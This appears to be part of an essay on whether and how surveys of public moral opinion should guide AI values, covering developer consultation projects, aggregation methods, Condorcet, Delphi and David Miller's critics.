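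The public's role was therefore advisory, and OpenAI made the decisions. There can be good reasons for this, since participants judged replies to individual prompts and, as OpenAI points out, didn't weigh erotica, for example, against children's safety. But OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules reflected what they had meant. It could have done so, because about 1,000 people had reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour in pilot studies it described in February 2025. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a framework for training and evaluating OpenAI's models, and says the company is investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

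There is less evidence of public input at Anthropic. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for steps towards public participation in Anthropic's method and found only the 2023 project. They cite the constitution Anthropic published in 2023, so their search doesn't show whether the public influenced the one that replaced it in January 2026.

### How considered the answers were

The table compares the four projects by the standards of earlier sections.

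| Project | Were people informed? | Did they see rival reasons? | Did researchers screen out non-normative answers? | Did they ask what could change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLURAL | No | No | Only by type of question | No |
| *Beyond Preferences* | No | No | No | No |
| Moral graph | No | Partly, through stories that favoured one value | Partly, by asking what lay behind slogans | No |
| OpenAI's survey | Only by sample replies | Partly, through replies that reflected different opinions | No, although people explained their rankings | No |

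These projects measure considered judgements badly, which isn't surprising because none of them set out to measure them. Developers who use the results should not describe them as what people think on reflection. The answers may also be unstable, as people's moral choices often are.

The lack of screening matters more when the answers are preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her relationships, a record of her choices looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. The team, which includes the creators of the moral graph, wants AI systems to represent values in a more structured way that keeps people's reasons. They admit that this work is still mostly theoretical.

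What people ask of AI probably depends on what they think can be changed about it. Many PRISM respondents wanted chatbots to admit when they are uncertain. Some may have asked for this only because they assume chatbots will always make things up. A survey could ask, "Suppose developers could easily build a chatbot that never invented facts but refused more questions. Should they?"

Developers could also combine the methods by giving respondents information and the main reasons on each side, asking for a judgement, and recording each respondent's reason for it. A pipeline like PLURAL's could then build its examples from that reason, and the respondent could check whether the preferred reply matches what she meant.

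### What happens to disagreement

Even perfectly considered answers will conflict, and the developer has to decide how the model should handle the disagreement. Suppose that 55 per cent of well-informed people call the higher earnings of talented people just and 45 per cent call them unjust. The developer could combine these answers in several ways.

| Method | What the chatbot does when someone asks | What is lost |
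|---|---|---|
| Majority | Always argues that the earnings are just | The view of 45 per cent of people |
| Average | Says that they are partly just | Both views, if nobody holds the one in the middle |
| Sampling | Argues "just" in 55 conversations out of 100 and "unjust" in 45 | Consistency |
| Report | Gives the main reasons for each view and says how many people hold it | A definite recommendation |
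| Choice | Argues from whichever view the user has selected | A challenge from the other side |

Averages can hide disagreement even when researchers check a model's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's average score on a dimension with the country's score. A model that gave a middle-of-the-scale answer every time would do as well on this test as one that gave each extreme answer half the time.

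Training can also turn a small majority into near unanimity. Agarwal and colleagues used a method called direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely compared with the alternatives. In the simplest case, the model chooses between two replies, A and B. If a share q of the examples prefers A, and training runs to completion, then

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β).

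A higher β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If 55 per cent of people prefer the reply "just", training multiplies the odds of that reply by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. A model that used to argue each side equally often would then argue "just" 88 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent if 60 per cent of people preferred it. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the formula shows that a model can learn from everyone's answers and still almost never express the minority's view.

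The models that Agarwal and colleagues trained also shrank the differences between countries, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Models trained simply to imitate the preferred replies kept 30 per cent.

Some researchers therefore want models to reproduce the whole distribution of people's views. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, point out that this is a different skill from moral reasoning. They define reproducing the distribution as predicting P(j | q, π), the probability that someone in population π gives judgement j on question q, and moral reasoning as reaching a judgement and justifying it by correctly applying a moral theory's principles to the case. A model could answer "just" exactly 55 per cent of the time but give reasons that don't support that answer, or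 it could reason well from Rawls's principles and reach a conclusion that most people reject.

Letting users choose a model's values avoids some of these problems. OpenAI suggests that it could one day offer several defaults based on different value systems, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think developers should consider adapting models to different values. This suits questions like the one about talent, where a user who reads a one-sided answer harms nobody else. It works less well for rules that protect other people, since someone who wants help with a fraud would choose the most permissive setting. The developer also still decides which views users can choose from. For the talent question, the best default seems to be to report the reasons on each side and how opinion is divided, and to argue for one side only if the user asks.

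### Keeping the answers up to date

People's values change, so an AI system that matches them today may not match them in ten years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model in which every person has an AI assistant. At each step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate of its user's values and the user's current values. If the values move at a steady speed v, the gap settles at v/λ. Suppose that support for a view rises by one percentage point a year, and yearly surveys let a developer close a quarter of the gap each time. The developer's estimate will end up four points too low. If the developer never repeats the survey, λ is zero and the gap grows by a point every year.

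The assistants in this model also influence their users, by pulling them back towards the values they held before. In the simulations of Tomašev and colleagues, strong influence of this kind could stop users from adapting when circumstances changed. Users went on trusting an assistant that agreed with them, even when its values and theirs were out of date. These results come from simulated people, but real chatbots can change political opinions in a single conversation. If they also change moral views, later surveys will partly measure the influence of earlier models. Researchers could look for this by asking respondents how much they use chatbots, and by comparing respondents who have discussed the survey question with a chatbot to those who have not, ideally after assigning them to the two groups at random.

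## How much authority measured opinion should have

Even with perfect and up-to-date survey results, an AI developer or a government needs a reason to follow them. The case for letting considered judgements guide moral and political choices might run like this:

1. Someone has to make a choice for many people who disagree about what is right.
2. These people hold considered judgements about the matter, or would form them if they knew the facts and weighed the main reasons.
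3. A survey can measure those judgements reasonably well.
4. If most people judge on reflection that something is right, that is a reason to do it.
5. The people in the survey can speak for everyone who should count.
6. No stronger reason, such as a basic right, favours a different choice.

Therefore, the choice should follow the considered judgements of most people in the survey.

Even a perfect measurement would not show that the judgements are a reason to do anything. The philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining how. If seventy per cent of well-informed people think a tax is unjust, it doesn't follow that the tax is unjust, or that a government should repeal it, unless one adds a moral premise. The table shows three ways to supply one.

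| Ground for following public judgement | Premise it adds | Whose views matter most |
|---|---|---|
| It is evidence of what is right | Considered judgements tend to be right, and we ought to do what is probably right | People who are likely to judge well |
| People have a right to a say | People ought to have a say in the rules they live under, even if they choose badly | Everyone who has to follow the rules |
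| Rules need acceptance to work | We ought to have rules that work, and they work only if people accept them | Everyone whose cooperation the rules need |

### Opinion as evidence

Public judgement could be evidence of what is right without determining it, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a room's temperature. Baderin (2013), in *Political Theory, Public Opinion and Real Politics*, defends using people's reactions to unfamiliar imaginary cases and detailed accounts of their own lives as evidence in this way. Someone who has lived on benefits, for example, may know of humiliations that would not occur to a philosopher. *Justice After Identity* likewise treats people's preferences as evidence for aligning AI but not as the final standard, since popularity would not make a discriminatory policy just.

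This answers Hume only if considered judgements are reliable, which is hard to establish because there is no agreed list of moral facts to check them against.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose a question has a right answer and each person independently has a 55 per cent chance of finding it. The majority in a group of 101 will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 almost always. If each person's chance is 45 per cent, the majority in the larger group will almost always be wrong.

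Shared mistakes also limit how much adding people improves a majority's accuracy. In an invented example, a common prejudice lowers everyone's chance of being right to 40 per cent on three questions in ten. On the other seven, the chance is just over 61 per cent, which makes the average 55 per cent. Even a majority of a million people will then be right only seven times in ten.

Shared prejudice was a problem for Delphi, an AI system that gave moral verdicts on everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements from online workers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi correctly predicted 92.8 per cent of the judgements it had not been trained on, but this figure measures agreement with the workers, who might have been wrong.

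In a revised version of the paper, the researchers warned that it takes further argument, which they did not offer, to show that everyone should agree with the dominant opinion. They said that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority. They also tested Delphi on 38 human rights for 213 social groups. It failed to affirm the right in 1.3 per cent of cases overall, and in about 6 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should have* a right rather than that they *have* it, the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent, so some of the errors may have reflected the world as it is rather than a view about how it ought to be.

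Critics feared that Delphi would reinforce popular opinion. Jiang and colleagues replied that the World Values Survey also reports moral views without endorsing them. The comparison is not very convincing, because a survey reports how many people hold each view, whereas Delphi answered "It's wrong". The critics' concern has since become more important. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that millions of people already use AI systems such as chatbots to help them make decisions.

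*Position* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, similarly argues that democratic consensus can produce bad norms even when the process is fair, since majorities have often endorsed discriminatory ones. But whoever writes an AI system's principles can be wrong too, so the fact that majorities are fallible is a reason to limit the weight of their judgement rather than ignore it.

### A right to a say, and the need for acceptance

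People can have a right to decide something even if they are likely to decide badly, just as adults may choose their own careers. *Public Opinion, Political Representation, and Democratic Choice* (Zenz 2015) argues that citizens have a right to govern themselves, and that their representatives therefore have a duty to weigh public opinion against their own view of the common good. One of its examples is the American health care reform of 2010. Many Democrats in Congress thought the reform was in the public interest and had campaigned for one like it, but polls showed that a majority opposed the bill. On Zenz's view, they should have weighed that opposition against their own judgement.

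Weighing public opinion requires knowing how strong it is. Suppose a representative scores two plans 8 and 3 out of 10 for the common good, while the public slightly prefers the second plan, by 6 to 5. If she gives both sets of scores equal weight, the first plan wins by 13 to 9. But if she knows only from a poll that the public prefers the second plan, she can't tell how strong that preference is, and any weights she chooses will only decide whether her view or the public's wins outright. Standard polls don't capture the strength of people's opinions or allow for their instability, so Zenz wants a measure that does both.

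Hume's complaint has little force here, because the argument has an explicit moral premise about self-government. But the right to self-government belongs to people as they are. If 1,000 people study a question for a weekend and change their minds, the millions who stayed at home have had no say and may still disagree. A survey of considered judgements can inform a vote but can't replace one. Baderin also denies that political theorists become more democratic by adjusting their principles to fit public attitudes.

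Acceptance matters for practical reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as the public's recognition that those with power over them are justified in having it. By this definition, even a safe and well-behaved AI system may lack it. The article compares AI with social media, where people kept asking why a few firms should control what they see and say online, despite improvements.

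But people can accept an unjust rule, sometimes because they can't imagine a different one. Acceptance shows that a rule will work, but we still need a reason to want it to work. Whether a rule works also depends more on what people think now than on what they would think on reflection, because their present views determine whether they obey or resist it.

The three grounds can lead to different decisions. Suppose that 70 per cent of informed people consider the higher earnings of talented people just, while a government plans a tax on the assumption that talent is undeserved luck. If the survey is evidence, ministers should become less confident of that assumption. If people have a right to a say, ministers may keep their opinion but should put the tax to the voters. If acceptance is what matters, ministers need to know how many people would evade the tax, and an ordinary poll might be more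 useful for that than a survey of informed people.

### David Miller and his critics

Miller, who thinks that people can deserve the rewards of their talents, gives public opinion a larger role. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he argues that different relationships call for different principles: equality among citizens, desert in associations such as markets, and need in close communities such as families. He tests this theory partly against what people believe, after correcting for factual errors, bad inferences and self-interest. On one reading, these corrected beliefs help to make something just and are not only evidence that it is. *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018) contains four criticisms of his method and his reply.

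Baderin draws on a problem raised by the philosopher David Enoch. A watch tracks the time, so its owner has a reason to keep the battery charged. If the watch *determined* the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and its owner would have no reason to look after it. Similarly, if public beliefs determine what is just, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first. Miller could answer that people's fundamental principles are what they really think and can correct their more superficial judgements.

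Baderin replies that people have no such stable order of principles. In a British study, participants opposed inheritance tax because it takes money from those who have worked hard for it. When interviewers pointed out that the heirs had not earned the money, participants still opposed the tax and looked for another reason, such as that the family as a whole deserved the money. Their opposition seems to have been more basic than the principle they first gave for it.

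Factual beliefs can depend on moral ones too. In another study, people read about a man who left a restaurant without paying. A week later, those who had read that he meant to steal remembered the bill as larger than those who had read that he rushed out because his daughter had been in an accident. Researchers therefore can't easily say what people would think if someone corrected their factual mistakes.

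The other critics raise different problems:

- Andreas Busen suggests that "what the people think" could mean the shared understanding in a society's practices and institutions. Philosophers could use it to criticise individual beliefs, but powerful groups may have shaped those institutions.
- Thomas Schramme worries that theorists who filter public beliefs may discard the ones they dislike. He thinks it safer to exclude beliefs because of how people formed them, for instance under coercion, than because of their content.
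- Luke Ulas points out that surveys don't show *why* people disagree. If they differ over whether an employee may use his influence to get a relative a job, Miller assumes they share his principles but disagree about whether family or workplace comes first. They may instead disagree about the principles.

Schramme also answers Hume by saying that this method involves no leap from "is" to "ought", because it starts from people's evaluations and not from value-free facts. This seems only half right. "Most people think the tax is just" describes an evaluation, but someone who considers the tax unjust can accept the description without changing her mind.

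Miller replies that it is worse for philosophers to rely on their own intuitions, because they contradict one another and many share the same biases. He cites figures from around 1999 in which 80 per cent of American philosophers were liberal and 5 per cent conservative, compared with 18 and 37 per cent of the public. He also suspects that philosophers adjust their intuitions to fit their theories. Few of them give desert the importance that the public does, perhaps because they have already concluded that nobody is responsible enough for their actions to deserve anything.

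Miller admits that he too starts with a theory before turning to the evidence, but he revises it when it doesn't fit. For example, people dividing rewards for performance favour equal shares more than his theory predicted, so he concluded that equality can also be a convenient default, as when acquaintances split a restaurant bill equally to avoid working out who owes what.

He accepts Baderin's point that principles don't control people's specific judgements. But he is trying to work out what people would believe if they thought consistently, and he says they have reason to accept those beliefs if they want to be rational.

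The argument about bias gives philosophers a good reason to consult the public, especially about talent and desert. It supports treating public beliefs as evidence, but doesn't show that those beliefs make anything just. Someone who believes in equal opportunity but opposes inheritance tax also can't use consistency alone to decide which view to give up. A survey could show her the conflict and let her decide.

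### Asking people how to settle moral disagreements

AI developers face a similar choice between philosophers and the public. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the technical problem of making AI systems follow rules from the normative problem of deciding what the rules should be, and notes that either experts or the affected public could decide. Developers could also choose a *reflection procedure*, a process meant to improve moral views or settle disagreement, and follow its results.

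*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans, run to find out whether people would accept this. About 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. Most of those who didn't think it immoral said they wouldn't change their minds even given strong evidence that the fetus was conscious.

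Respondents then said how far they agreed with seven statements about what makes a social policy good. Four were about where the policy comes from: an elected body, a team of world-class experts, a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, or very long thought. The other three were that the policy maximises happiness, has most people's consent, or has the agreement of the respondent's friends and family. The researchers call all seven "mechanisms", though maximising happiness is a goal. The table shows how agreement changed across four scenarios.

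| Scenario | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| No details | Positive for all seven, but close to neutral for world-class experts and for friends and family |
| A future society of well-meaning people who are much cleverer than anyone today | Higher |
| The same society reaches the opposite of the respondent's view | Lower than in the previous scenario |
| The same society reaches the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion | Lower still, but positive for all except friends and family |

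This suggests that people who will never agree about abortion might still agree on how to decide about it. But the sample was not nationally representative, and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Respondents also expected every procedure to move towards their own views, and the more they expected this, the more they agreed. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation can explain only part of the agreement.

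If a future society of much cleverer and better-informed people of good will rejected your view, you would have a reason to doubt it. But a respondent could sensibly agree with a procedure that relies on such people and still refuse to defer to any real parliament or panel of experts. A positive average can also hide strong opposition. If 70 per cent of people mildly agree (+1) and 30 per cent strongly disagree (−2), the average is +0.1, even though the 30 per cent might resist the result fiercely.

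Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found in a follow-up that changing the wording of the answers made little difference. But agreement fell when the decision-makers had different moral or political views from the respondent, or when the survey reminded people that decision-makers have flaws. It was also much lower when benevolent AIs, rather than benevolent humans, made society's decisions. Respondents seem to have judged the procedures partly by who would run them.

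A third survey, also called *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, asked 1,000 Americans who or what should determine the instructions for a powerful AI acting as an assistant, a government adviser or a robot. Letting the company decide was the least popular option. Following the user's values was popular for the assistant and the robot but unpopular for the government adviser. The most popular option was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and choose what it believed would be best for society.

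That result is less informative than it looks, because few people would object to the best outcome for society. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and someone who thinks it is a woman's right could both choose this option, each expecting the AI to agree with them. The preference is also surprising, because the instruction leaves so much to the AI and the follow-up found such distrust of AI decision-makers. The results may differ because the AIs in the follow-up ruled a whole society, while these ones advised or worked for people.

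### Three possible targets

A developer could aim an AI system at people's current views, at their considered views, or at the output of a procedure they accept.

| Target | What the AI follows on talent and earnings | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current views | What people say when asked today | People recognise the views as their own | Guesses and prejudices are included |
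| Considered views | What people say after learning the facts and weighing the main reasons | Fewer answers rest on mistakes | The result may depend on who chose the facts and reasons, and most people took no part |
| Output of an accepted procedure | Whatever the procedure concludes, perhaps something nobody believes today | It might correct an error that almost everyone shares | People accept it without knowing the result |

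People may also accept several procedures that lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose that, of 100 people, 80 accept a democratic vote and 75 accept an expert debate, and that the voters judge the higher earnings just while the experts judge them unjust. At least 55 of the 100 accept both procedures and are therefore committed to opposite conclusions. The surveys found broad support for several procedures, so a developer can't tell from them which one to use. Respondents also answered quickly, without having seen arguments about the procedures, so their support may not itself be a considered judgement.

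Some proposals rely on *idealised values*, which no survey could measure. These are what people would value under ideal conditions, such as full information and perfect reasoning. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would have to predict these values, and nobody could check its prediction by asking people. If Baderin is right that people have no fixed order of principles, there may also be no single answer to predict. The same person might reach one view after reading philosophy for a century and another after living among people unlike herself.

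Considered views seem the best of these targets for now, because people can at least examine the result and object to it. They should know the drawbacks when they do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend asking people about specific values for AI together with their trade-offs. Minorities need protection whichever target a developer chooses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that even Anthropic's publicly written constitution involved a kind of majority rule.

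### Who is left out

*Position* observes that an AI system "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever people the developer had the budget to sample. Delphi, for instance, mostly reflected American values and rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. If a survey covered countries with 60 per cent of the world's people, and 55 per cent of respondents considered a practice just, the worldwide share could be anywhere from 33 to 73 per cent, depending on the views of people in the other countries. Researchers could narrow this range by surveying more countries.

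Surveys can't include people who are not yet born. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* warns that powerful AI could "lock in" present values, with potentially catastrophic moral results. One remedy would be to ask respondents to choose a policy as if they didn't know which generation they would belong to, a version of Rawls's "veil of ignorance". But *Justice After Identity* points out that a wealthy person who imagines not knowing her position still has a lifetime's experience of wealth. Similarly, respondents who imagine not knowing their generation still have experience only of the present. The paper suggests that language models might come closer to impartiality because their training text contains many human standpoints. But none of that text was written by people who are not yet born.

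The grounds for following public judgement also have very different implications for animals. Animals can't exercise a right to a say, although a human might speak for them. They can't refuse to accept a rule either, so a government that cared only about acceptance could ignore them unless enough people objected on their behalf. Informed human judgement could still be evidence of what people owe to animals. Most respondents to the survey by Hobbhahn and colleagues didn't think it immoral to eat meat, but some said they would change their minds if animals had human-like consciousness. Better information about animal minds might change the result. But most of these respondents presumably eat meat, so they aren't impartial. Researchers could ask some respondents to judge as if they might be born as one of the animals, and compare their answers with those of respondents asked the ordinary question.
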